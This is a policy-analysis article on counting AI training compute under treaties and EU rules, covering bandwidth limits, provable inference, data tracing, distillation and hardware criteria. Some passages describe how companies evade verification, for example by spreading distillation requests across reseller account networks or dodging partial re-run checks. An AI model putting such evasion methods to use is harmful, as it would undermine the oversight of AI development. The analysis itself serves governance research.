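The limit relies on gradients being much larger than text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, each pod must send about 810 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second. A pod reading prompts at full speed needs about 85 kB of tokens per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

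Developers could narrow that gap by compressing the gradients and sending them less often. The proposal assumes each would cut the required bandwidth a hundredfold, leaving 13.1 MB per second, still about 100 times the limit. Loading the Llama model at the permitted speed would take about 75 days, so the proposal suggests opening a fast connection periodically, for example every 48 hours.

The limit would also slow reinforcement learning spread across pods. Fully refreshing a 671-billion-weight model, at one byte per weight, would take 62 days. If only 0.0655% of the weights changed, the refresh would be about 2.2 GB and take five hours. The 650 refreshes in a run like R1-Zero's, which took eight days, would then take about 130 days. These sparse refreshes would make the run about 16 times slower, which a determined government might accept, while full refreshes would make it about 5,000 times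 slower. Each of R1-Zero's refreshes followed 16 updates, so the real transfers would probably be larger and slower.

A smaller run could avoid the limit by staying inside one pod, where the weights never cross a slow link. R1-Zero's run took 101,000 GPU-hours, which would take 128 similar chips about 33 days if the work scaled evenly and fit in memory.

Full soft labels take 200 kB per token, so under the bandwidth limit a pod could send them for less than one token per second, which is too slow to be useful. Keeping only 20 probabilities per token would raise this to about 1,000 tokens per second, around a fortieth of the speed at which a pod reads text. A teacher and student that fit in the same pod would also avoid this restriction.

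The limit would barely affect synthetic data. A pod generating text at the speed the proposal assumes produces about 8,000 tokens, or 17 kB, per second, which is roughly a seventh of the limit. A hundred pods could write a trillion tokens in about two weeks, using a model that each pod loaded during a single fast-connection period. The proposal acknowledges that its limits would not prevent this kind of inference and might stop working if synthetic data generation came to dominate training costs. Lowering the limit would not help much, because replies to customers need the same bandwidth.

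### Proving which model wrote a reply

Another way to check a generator is to have its operator declare which model it runs and prove that its replies came from that model. Anthropic released a research prototype for this, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

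The operator publishes a 6.5 MB digital fingerprint of the model's weights, called a commitment. For each request, it generates a proof that links the prompt and reply to that fingerprint. Anyone with the fingerprint, prompt, reply and proof can check the link without seeing the weights. Checking takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and needs no GPU.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. One H100 GPU could process about 110 tokens per second, and each 18.78 MB proof covered a 1,024-token request. Proving used 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as vLLM, the standard inference engine. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that vLLM was reading prompts in this comparison. Writing text takes more GPU time per token, so the multiple would be lower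 when the model is generating text.

The time needed for a proof has still fallen quickly. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) repeats Anthropic's figure of 14.3 hours for an earlier system, VerInf, to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

Proving all of a large generator's output would still take a lot of compute and storage. At 110 tokens per second on each H100, proving a trillion tokens would take 2.5 million GPU-hours, nearly as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The proofs would take up about 18 PB, over 4,000 times as much as the text. An inspector could instead ask for proofs of a random 1% of replies, which would cut the GPU time to about 25,000 hours.

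FlashProve can't yet cover typical reasoning rollouts. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, while the samples DeepSeek collected for R1 averaged 5,355. It also requires deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token. GRPO would then learn nothing, because all 16 answers to a question would be identical. Ticong reports a scoring option that accepts other tokens but gives a weaker guarantee.

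The proof also applies to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while ordinary engines use floating-point numbers. When Anthropic's researchers scored 192 replies from an ordinary engine, none matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. An honest operator using standard software could therefore fail an exact check.

An approach that takes less compute is to run the declared model again on a sample of recorded prompts and replies. Small differences in arithmetic can cause mismatches here too. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* gives an example in which the generator produced "that", while the trainer, using the same weights, gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break. A check would need to allow for such differences or require both sides to use identical software.

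Neither method would reveal how the operator used the reply. If a company declares an approved model and uses it to write training text, every proof is valid, because the approved model did write the text. According to Infobae, one use Anthropic suggests is helping regulators ensure that companies serve only approved models, but a company generating training text with an approved model would pass that test. The proofs also don't rule out that the chips produced other replies.

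The fingerprints could still provide some evidence of reinforcement learning. Each refresh changes the weights, so the operator would need a new fingerprint for every version, and a long list of fingerprints would show that the model kept changing. But FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to prepare a fingerprint, and R1-Zero's weights changed about every 18 minutes. With a frozen teacher, the operator could use the same fingerprint for about 16 million requests before repeating the preparation.

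### Tracing training data back to its generator

The test in the Joint Research Centre study depends on which weights produced a text and which weights were updated using it. A proof like FlashProve's can establish the first, but an inspector needs evidence from the trainer to establish the second. The trainer is also the part of the pipeline that is easiest to detect from chip and power measurements.

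One of the example rules in Cankaya's draft would require developers to commit to every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and to the training data used between checkpoints. To commit to the data, the developer gives the inspector a hash, a short string computed from it. The developer keeps the data but cannot change it later without changing the hash. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also propose re-running parts of declared work to check that it happened as claimed.

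Applied to reinforcement learning, these ideas could work as follows:

1. Network taps at the generator hash all outgoing traffic, and the inspector stores the hashes with the times they arrived.
2. The developer gives the inspector hashes of each batch of training data and of the trainer's checkpoints.
3. The inspector picks some batches at random, and the developer loads the data into a sealed computing environment at its own site.
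4. Software there repeats the updates and checks that the declared data and starting weights produce the declared new weights.
5. The software searches the generator's records for the same text. A match identifies the servers that sent it and the time.
6. The software re-runs the declared generating model on the text to confirm which weights wrote it.

The inspector could then add the generator's forward passes to the trained model's total. Checking a small random sample of batches can still be a strong deterrent. If 5% of the batches contained false declarations, an inspector who checked 100 random batches would miss all of them about 0.6% of the time.

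Storing checkpoints would take more space than storing the text. To repeat an update exactly, the inspector needs the trainer's 32-bit weights. Over 99% of them change at every step, so saving only the changes wouldn't help. For a 671-billion-weight model, each copy takes up 2.7 TB, plus the optimizer's records. Saving a copy after each of R1-Zero's 10,400 updates would require 28 PB, while saving one every 100 updates would require about 280 TB. At the speeds estimated earlier, repeating 100 updates would take roughly 40 to 85 GPU-hours.

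The method works best for rollouts, which reach the trainer within minutes and are usually unedited. The taps hash groups of network packets, not whole documents, so the operator would also have to list which hashes belong to which text. Any rewriting breaks the match, as when DeepSeek used V3 to make R1-Zero's reasoning readable for an early dataset. The training text then came from V3, so a trace would lead to V3's chips, and the inspector would have to search the prompts sent to V3 to find R1-Zero's part.

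Tracing back from the trainer also finds only the text the trainer used. The Commission's guidelines count discarded samples too, so the inspector would need to look up everything the generator produced for the same prompts. Even that could miss some computation. In the run that discarded 60% of its attempts, the generator abandoned unfinished ones once it had enough for a batch, and their tokens may never have crossed a monitored link.

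Much of this remains untested. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to detect data designed to fool partial re-runs and how to confirm from network traffic that a cluster did only the declared work. They expect that operators could get around these checks until research makes substantial progress. Cankaya does not settle how much hidden reinforcement learning would be enough to defeat an agreement.

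Even a reliable trace would work only for text generated on monitored chips after the monitoring began. If the inspector found no match for a training document, the document could have come from a person, a public dataset or a model running elsewhere, and the trainer's records might not show which.

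## Who accounts for a teacher model run by another company?

In practice, nobody counts the compute used by a teacher model that another company runs. The European Commission's guidelines appear to require the student model's developer to count the teacher's forward passes, but that developer seldom knows enough about the teacher to calculate their compute.

The problem arises whenever the chips used to generate a text and the chips used to train on it have different owners. A developer may pay for API access to a model and train on its replies. It may also download published text that others generated with an open model, or buy a dataset that a third party collected from someone else's model.

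### What each company's hardware would show

The company that runs the teacher model treats the student's developer as a customer. It receives prompts and generates text replies on its chips, as it does for everyone else. If it returns only text, it also produces none of the bulky soft-label traffic that could reveal distillation.

The volume on each account can look ordinary too. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. That averages at most 26 exchanges per account per day, and a programmer using a coding assistant could easily send more.

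An inspector looking at the student's side would find a small training run. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, one pass over them took about $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, or 16 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. A detector could correctly label that job as training, but the job would still look like the fine-tuning that many universities do.

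Erben and colleagues list external verification among the advantages of compute thresholds, because third parties such as cloud companies could potentially check how much computation a developer used. When another company runs the teacher model, the student developer's cloud company could confirm only the computation used to train the student.

### Three ways to charge the student

The earlier example of a student with 5 billion active weights, trained once on 2 trillion tokens from a teacher ten times its size, shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose another company owns the teacher and trained it on 40 trillion tokens. This is a reasonable figure, since the European Commission lists two much smaller models trained on 36 trillion. Training the teacher then took $6 \times 5 \times 10^{10} \times 4 \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

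| What the rule charges to the student | FLOP added | Student's total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the teacher | 0 | $6 \times 10^{22}$ |
| The teacher's inference | $2 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ |
| The teacher's inference and its whole training run | $1.22 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.23 \times 10^{25}$ |

The largest total is about 200 times the smallest. Depending on which total is used, the same student model falls below both of the EU's thresholds, between them or above both.

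The gap widens as the dataset shrinks. If the developer fine-tuned the student on only 20 billion of the teacher's tokens, generating them would take $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and training on them would take $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. The teacher's training run would still have taken $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, 20,000 times the compute used to train the student on those tokens.

Leaving out the compute of a teacher run by another company is easy, since the student's developer knows every number it needs. But it favours buying text over generating it. Under a rule that counts synthetic data, a company that ran the teacher itself would report $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, while a competitor that bought the same text would report $6 \times 10^{22}$. A company could also lower its total by moving the teacher into a subsidiary and paying for the output.

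Counting the teacher's inference toward the student's training compute removes that advantage, and the amount added grows with the amount of text. The calculation requires the number of active weights in the teacher and the number of tokens it processed, which makers of closed models often don't disclose. The result also doesn't reflect the teacher's quality, because a badly trained model with 50 billion active weights uses as many FLOP per token as an excellent one of the same size.

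Adding the teacher's whole training run to the student's total is meant to account for the ability the student inherits. But the amount added would be the same whether the teacher supplied 10,000 answers or 2 trillion tokens, so a university's fine-tuned model could count as if it had taken a frontier training run. Public web text also contains a lot of chatbot output, so a strict version of the rule would give almost every new model several teachers.

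A compromise would divide the teacher's training compute among all the tokens it ever generates. If the teacher generated 1,000 trillion tokens over its lifetime, the 2 trillion in the example would account for 0.2% of that compute, or $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. That is about an eighth of the compute used to generate those tokens, so including it would change the total little. Nobody could calculate this share until the host retired the model.

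If a rule adds up FLOP, counting the teacher's inference toward the student's total seems the most defensible approach. If the concern is the student's capabilities, it makes more sense for the student to inherit the teacher's legal status, as in the New York bill described earlier, though a regulator would still have to find out which model was the teacher.

### The EU's rule on distilled models

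A summary of the Commission's guidelines by the law firm DLA Piper describes something close to the largest count. According to the summary, developers of distilled or quantised versions (which store each weight in fewer bits) of models trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP must take into account the FLOP used to create the original model, so a smaller version would still be a general-purpose model if the original was one.

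The European Commission's guidelines, however, exclude the compute used to train a distillation parent. The exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the parent can be a different model. The exclusion also has no condition about who owns the parent. It therefore covers a teacher that another company built, and the $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in the example would not count toward the student's total.

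DLA Piper's reading has more support when a company distils its own model. The Commission counts a provider's later development as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends. So a provider's small distilled version may legally be the same model as the large one, with the same duties. The outcome would resemble DLA Piper's, but because of how a model is defined, not because FLOP are added. It is unclear how this fits with an exclusion that applies even when the parent and the distilled model are the same model.

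The Commission has separate rules for a company that modifies someone else's model, but they don't fit distillation through an interface either, because the teacher's weights never change. The rules could apply to the student's base model. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers modified Qwen, but their run fell far short of the one-third threshold that would make them its provider. DLA Piper has seen institutions quickly change what open models could do by fine-tuning them with modest datasets and far less compute than the threshold, so the one-third test would miss those changes.

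The Commission's rule that private synthetic data counts makes no exception for a teacher's forward passes on another company's chips. On the most natural reading, replies from a paid interface count, since anyone can buy access but only the customer receives those particular replies. The same goes for a private dataset from a third party. Text that an open model's users have published falls under the exemption for public data.

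A student's developer would find this hard to obey if the teacher is closed, because it would have to guess the teacher's size and could not honestly claim to be within the permitted 30% margin. Companies that modify a model without knowing its training compute face a similar problem, and the Commission gave them a fixed figure to use instead. That figure is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP otherwise. The Commission gives distillers no such figure.

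The guidelines don't settle whether the compute used to generate bought conversations counts. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a contract, and a reseller later sells the transcript to a developer. The forward pass seems not to count under recital 111, because nobody ran it to improve a model, but it seems to count under the Commission's sentence on synthetic data, because it generated private text that a model then learned from.

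### What the companies claim

In 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of distilling OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a US House committee that Chinese companies were using "third-party routers" to get around access restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI also wrote that these companies had moved beyond copying reasoning to pipelines that combine synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and preference training.

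The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. Accusations against Alibaba followed in June and September. The September figure below comes from ClawBeat's summary of press coverage, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), and may overlap with the June figure.

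| Accused company | Month of claim (2026) | Exchanges claimed | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | February | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | June | 28.8 million | Not itemised |
| Alibaba | September | 151 million | Reasoning of two Claude Opus models |

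Converting Anthropic's count of exchanges into FLOP requires the number of tokens and the size of the models, and Anthropic published neither. If an exchange averaged 5,000 tokens and the teacher had 200 billion active weights, which are both guesses, the February exchanges took about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The 151 million exchanges took about $3 \times 10^{23}$, or 3% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Coding agents reread long files, so the true figure could be ten times higher, but that is still under a third of the threshold. Even if regulators counted all of this inference toward the accused companies' training compute, it probably wouldn't be enough on its own to put a model over the threshold.

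One alleged use would leave no teacher text in the student's training data. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, as a reward model for reinforcement learning. The chips running Claude would have processed each answer to produce a score, but an inspector who traced the training text back to its generator would find only DeepSeek's own model.

These claims come from a company that competes with the accused and campaigns for restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic describes its evidence but did not include the underlying records in its post. It says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. The Reuters review supports part of Anthropic's account. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba's researchers openly described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. So Chinese developers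 do train on American models' output, but it is unclear how much.

### Replies from China and action in Washington

None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the claims. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*. The article quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls the accusation a way to "kick away the ladder".

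Moonshot has denied that distillation explains its progress. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the company told Chinese media its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to the architecture. That explanation leaves open whether Moonshot collected Claude's replies. Lin also reports that OpenAI disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

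A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments, The Straits Times reports. Accusations that US developers have themselves trained on other people's work without permission weaken their position.

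American officials had formally made the accusation by then. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a White House warning in April, and TechRadar reports that the State Department asked its diplomats to raise the issue abroad. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said that the companies spread their requests over model providers, cloud platforms and access resellers to make them harder to detect, and that the Chinese government was probably aware.

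Penalties have come more slowly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, would be "on the table" for industrial-scale covert distillation. By mid-October the government had put no company on the list for such distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in certain overseas data centres. The rule could constrain a student model's training run, but it does not cover text bought through an interface.

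Nobody in these exchanges has proposed counting the teacher's FLOP, but the dispute over how much distillation explains Chinese models' progress matters for how to count them. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. If the official is right, a few times $10^{23}$ FLOP of another company's inference helps a student far more than the same amount of its own pre-training, and any of the smaller counts would understate what the student gained.

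### What a provider can see in accounts and queries

Hosts have detected distillation by looking at who their customers are and what they ask. Anthropic says it saw shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing across the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek, and used request metadata to trace some of them to specific researchers. Many of the prompts looked innocent individually, but the campaigns could be detected when variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

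The MiniMax case shows how much a provider can learn from such records. Anthropic says it detected the activity before MiniMax released the model being trained, and matched the timing to MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A customer with an ordinary product might also switch to a better model, though rarely that fast, so the inference that MiniMax trained on the replies rests on the whole pattern.

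This evidence comes from account details, payment records, internet addresses and the prompts themselves, not from hardware. The host can read these, but an electrical current probe or a tap on encrypted traffic would not capture them.

Distillers can hide the pattern. Anthropic describes commercial services that resell access to Claude through large networks of accounts and replace each account when it is banned. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Stricter identity checks would help, but Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate's Judiciary Committee that AI companies must weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. Zhou reports that Anthropic no longer lets customers edit a conversation's history in ways that help them extract the model's reasoning.

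Requests from real users are even harder to detect. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls buying third-party conversations an elusive route, though direct attacks may be simple enough to stop. According to ClawBeat, Anthropic accuses some developers of buying transcripts from resellers and of silently sending their own customers' requests to Claude. In both cases a person with a genuine question wrote the prompt, so the host finds nothing in its content to flag.

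When a host identifies a group of accounts, it could calculate the FLOP used to generate their replies, since it knows its model's size and the number of tokens processed. It cannot tell which replies the student's developer kept, or who received any that a reseller sold on. The developer knows what it trained on but not how large the teacher was. Counting the teacher's inference toward the student's training compute would therefore require records from both companies, which may be competitors in countries that don't trust each other.

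## What would a hardware criterion count by mistake?

A hardware criterion broad enough to count rollouts and synthetic data as training would also count customer chatbots, safety tests and office software. A regulator might still want one because it often can't get company records, for example when a competitor abroad runs the teacher model used for distillation. Narrower criteria wrongly count less of this other work but miss some rollouts and synthetic data. Whether some forward passes should count can also change after the chips have run them, because a company may later train on the outputs.

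### Ordinary work that looks like a generator

Each kind of work in this table consists of forward passes that normally lead to no weight update.

| Work | What it has in common with a generator |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | Writes text with the same engines |
| Best-of-many sampling | Writes many answers to one prompt, scores them and discards most |
| Evaluating fresh checkpoints | Receives new weights often and runs tasks that software scores |
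| Misuse classifiers | Read finished answers and output a score, as a reward model does |
| Internal coding agents | Exchange commands with a sandbox and keep their output inside the company |
| Batch document processing | Starts with all its prompts and has no user waiting for a reply |
| Synthetic text for testing or sale | Writes large volumes to storage from weights that never change |

A service that uses best-of-many sampling might write 16 answers to a customer's question, as DeepSeek's generator did for each problem, and show only the best. If the company saves the answers with their scores, it has a dataset it could use for preference training, even if it never does.

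Misuse classifiers and document processing mostly read text, which creates a different risk. In Kimpson's experiments, a classifier built to a published recipe labelled every window of declared prompt reading as training. A detector could therefore mistake this work for the trainer itself. (Batch jobs can also imitate the training rhythm on a facility's power meter.)

A monitor based only on recordings of declared work can make a similar mistake when an operator adds a harmless service. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings of permitted work, the monitor flagged all the prompt reading. A hospital could set off the alarm without breaking any rule if it had recorded its chatbot only writing answers, then began giving it long patient files to read.

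Synthetic text is the hardest case. Suppose a software company uses a frozen model to generate invented patient records for testing a hospital database. The model writes a large batch of text to storage, exactly as it would for a training corpus. If the company sells the records, the buyer decides how they are used.

### Three criteria applied to the same chips

In an invented example, a company spends 100 units of chip time on forward passes: 40 on serving customers, 5 on safeguards, 10 on evaluations, 15 on internal agents, 20 on rollouts and 10 on synthetic data for its next model. Only the rollouts and synthetic data feed training, so the right count is 30.

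An inspector could apply one of three criteria:

- **All passes:** count every forward pass.
- **Changing weights:** count passes on weights that the operator replaces at least once a day.
- **Stored text:** count passes whose output the company keeps for more than a day.

The changing-weights criterion resembles a proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* to tell training from other work by monitoring values in memory. The paper rates the idea as moderately feasible, with less than three years of development.

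The results depend on several assumptions. The company refreshes the rollout weights several times an hour and runs every evaluation on a new checkpoint, but keeps its other models unchanged for weeks. It stores three quarters of its customers' conversations, because contracts forbid storing the rest. It also stores all output from evaluations and internal agents. The safeguards output only scores. The trainer deletes each rollout after training on it.

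| Work | Units | All passes | Changing weights | Stored text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 40 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Safeguards | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Internal agents | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Rollouts | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Synthetic data | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total counted** | 100 | 100 | 30 | 65 |
| Correctly counted | | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Missed | | 0 | 10 | 20 |
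| Wrongly counted | | 70 | 10 | 55 |

The changing-weights criterion gives the right total only because two errors cancel. It misses 10 units of synthetic data and wrongly adds 10 units of evaluations. That would not matter to a regulator who needed only the total, but an inspector visiting the flagged chips would find a third of them running evaluations.

The stored-text criterion does worse than chance. Of the 65 units it counts, 15% feed training, compared with 57% of the 35 units it leaves out. If the company kept its rollouts for debugging, the criterion would count all 30 units that feed training, but it would still wrongly count 55 others. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the company deletes its rollouts.

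Combining the criteria doesn't help. Only evaluations have both changing weights and stored text, so requiring both would count 10 units, none of which feed training. Accepting either would count all 30 units that feed training, but also 55 that don't.

The number of mistakes also depends on which rule the inspector is enforcing. The right answer of 30 units follows the European Commission's approach, which exempts evaluations. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay on preventing superintelligence, counts every computation that could have affected a model's output. That could include evaluations that influenced a training decision and internal agents that wrote training code. The right answer could then be as high as 55, in which case the changing-weights criterion would miss 25 units and wrongly count none.

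### When customers' conversations become training data

The company in the example doesn't train on its customers' conversations, but many real companies do. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products whether it could train on their chats. It keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years, and everyone else's for 30 days. *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April GitHub would train on what users of its Copilot coding assistant type and receive on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, unless they opted out. The change doesn't apply to the Business or Enterprise plans.

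These choices can change whether the output of a forward pass is eligible for training, long after the pass has run. According to *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a summary from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), Anthropic leaves old chats out of training unless the user reopens them. A reply that Claude wrote in early 2025 could therefore become eligible for training if the user asked a follow-up question in the same chat a year later. If the user deletes the chat, Anthropic won't use it in future training.

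Inference engines usually process many customers' requests together, so a single forward pass could produce one token for a GitHub Free user and another for an Enterprise customer. (GitHub's announcement doesn't describe how it groups requests.) GitHub may later train on the first token but not on the second. No measurement of the chip could separate the two, because it computed them at the same time.

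The model that wrote a reply may not be the model that learns from it. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that GitHub may share the data with its parent company, Microsoft, but not with other companies that supply models. GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, said that training on Microsoft employees' data had already led users to accept more of the assistant's suggestions, though the article gives no figure for the improvement.

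A regulator would have to decide how much of the original computation to count. Suppose the company in the example selects one conversation in a hundred for training. Those conversations took 0.4 of the 40 units, but the Commission's guidelines include discarded data when a provider trains on private synthetic text. Under a literal reading, all 40 units could count, a hundred times as much.

The smaller figure makes more sense, because the company would have answered its customers even if it had no plans to train on the replies. The European Commission's argument for counting discarded samples therefore doesn't apply to the other 99 conversations. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, likewise propose that companies separately disclose the customer inference they later train on.

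### Products that learn from their users

In most products, customers' conversations reach a training run only after a delay, if at all. S&P Global (2026) notes that most generative AI systems don't update their weights while people use them, and that their apparent learning comes from information in the prompt. Cursor, the code-editor company, is an exception because it uses customers' sessions as rollouts.

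Cursor began with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it and 0 when the model suggests nothing. If the user would accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. (The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated.) Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

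Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights and tests the new version before release. In a comparative test with real users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

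RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* explains how to reproduce Cursor's method with RLinf, a reinforcement learning framework. For example, the software records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds.

A forward pass in such a product serves a customer and generates rollout data at the same time. If the company in the worked example adopted the method, the changing-weights criterion would also count its 40 units of customer serving as training. Whether that would be a mistake depends on the purpose of counting. The tokens are used for training just as rollouts from a simulated environment are, which is a reason to include them. But the chips would have generated them for customers anyway, so including them could make a popular product's training run look larger than an unpopular product's, even if both models learned the same amount.

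Changing the definition of "often" wouldn't solve this. R1-Zero received new weights about every 18 minutes, Tab about every two hours and Composer no more than once every five hours. A cutoff of one hour would include R1-Zero and exclude both Cursor products, but it would also exclude a developer who generated rollouts in large batches and refreshed the weights twice a day. A cutoff of one day would include that developer, but also Cursor's customers.

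Continuous learning also has no natural end at which to add up the training compute. Suppose Composer had 37 billion active weights, as DeepSeek-V3 does, and made one training pass over 5 billion new tokens every five hours. Both figures are guesses. Generating the tokens would take about $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP a year, and the updates another $1.9 \times 10^{24}$. The total is about a quarter of the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold, so continuous learning alone could take Composer past it after four years of ordinary use.

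### Evaluations that influence training

Evaluations can also contribute to training, to different degrees. A developer might train directly on the successful transcripts. It might instead choose which new training tasks to write based on the tasks the model failed. Or its engineers might read the scores and change a setting in the next run.

The Commission's exemption for "purely diagnostic" evaluations seems to stop applying if the developer trains on the transcripts, but the evaluation compute should stay excluded if engineers only learn from the scores. Using the model's failures to choose new tasks falls between these two cases, especially if software makes the choice. Under the definition in *Keep the Future Human*, the compute in all three cases would probably count.

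Evaluation is hard to separate from training when a model is continuously updated, as Cursor's Composer is. A new version reaches customers only if it passes Cursor's tests, and those customers' sessions supply the data for the next update. The test results therefore affect which model generates the training data, even if the test transcripts are never part of it.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count everything a developer does in developing the final system, including testing, except work done only to reduce risks to society. A test of coding ability would count, while a test for national security risks would not, although both could run on the same chips with the same checkpoint. The exemption also covers fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, even though this updates its weights. They acknowledge that developers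 can present capability work as safety work, so they would require an auditable justification for each exemption.

### What each mistake costs

Counting ordinary inference as training can make a small service appear to violate a treaty. Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot on 64 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, at 5% utilisation. The chips would perform about $10^{23}$ FLOP in a year. The draft treaty described earlier would allow existing models to receive up to $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training. If an inspector counted every forward pass as training, the chatbot would use up that allowance in a year without being trained at all, and the hospital might have to switch it off.

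A minimum size would keep a hospital's computing from being counted by mistake. Baker and colleagues, for example, limit their verification proposals to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. But many hospitals and other small customers rent chips from the same cloud companies, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that a single actor might be coordinating all of a cloud's apparently separate customers. An inspector who followed that advice would add the customers' chips together, and the minimum would no longer exempt the small customers.

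Counting safety tests also gives developers a reason to test less. Under the changing-weights criterion, the company in the example could reduce its count from 30 to 20 by skipping evaluations of fresh checkpoints. Casper and colleagues propose their exemption to avoid this incentive. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on a draft of the Commission's guidelines, similarly warns that companies modifying an existing model might avoid minor safety improvements if small changes could push the model over the threshold. The industry has an interest in looser rules, but the incentive would exist regardless.

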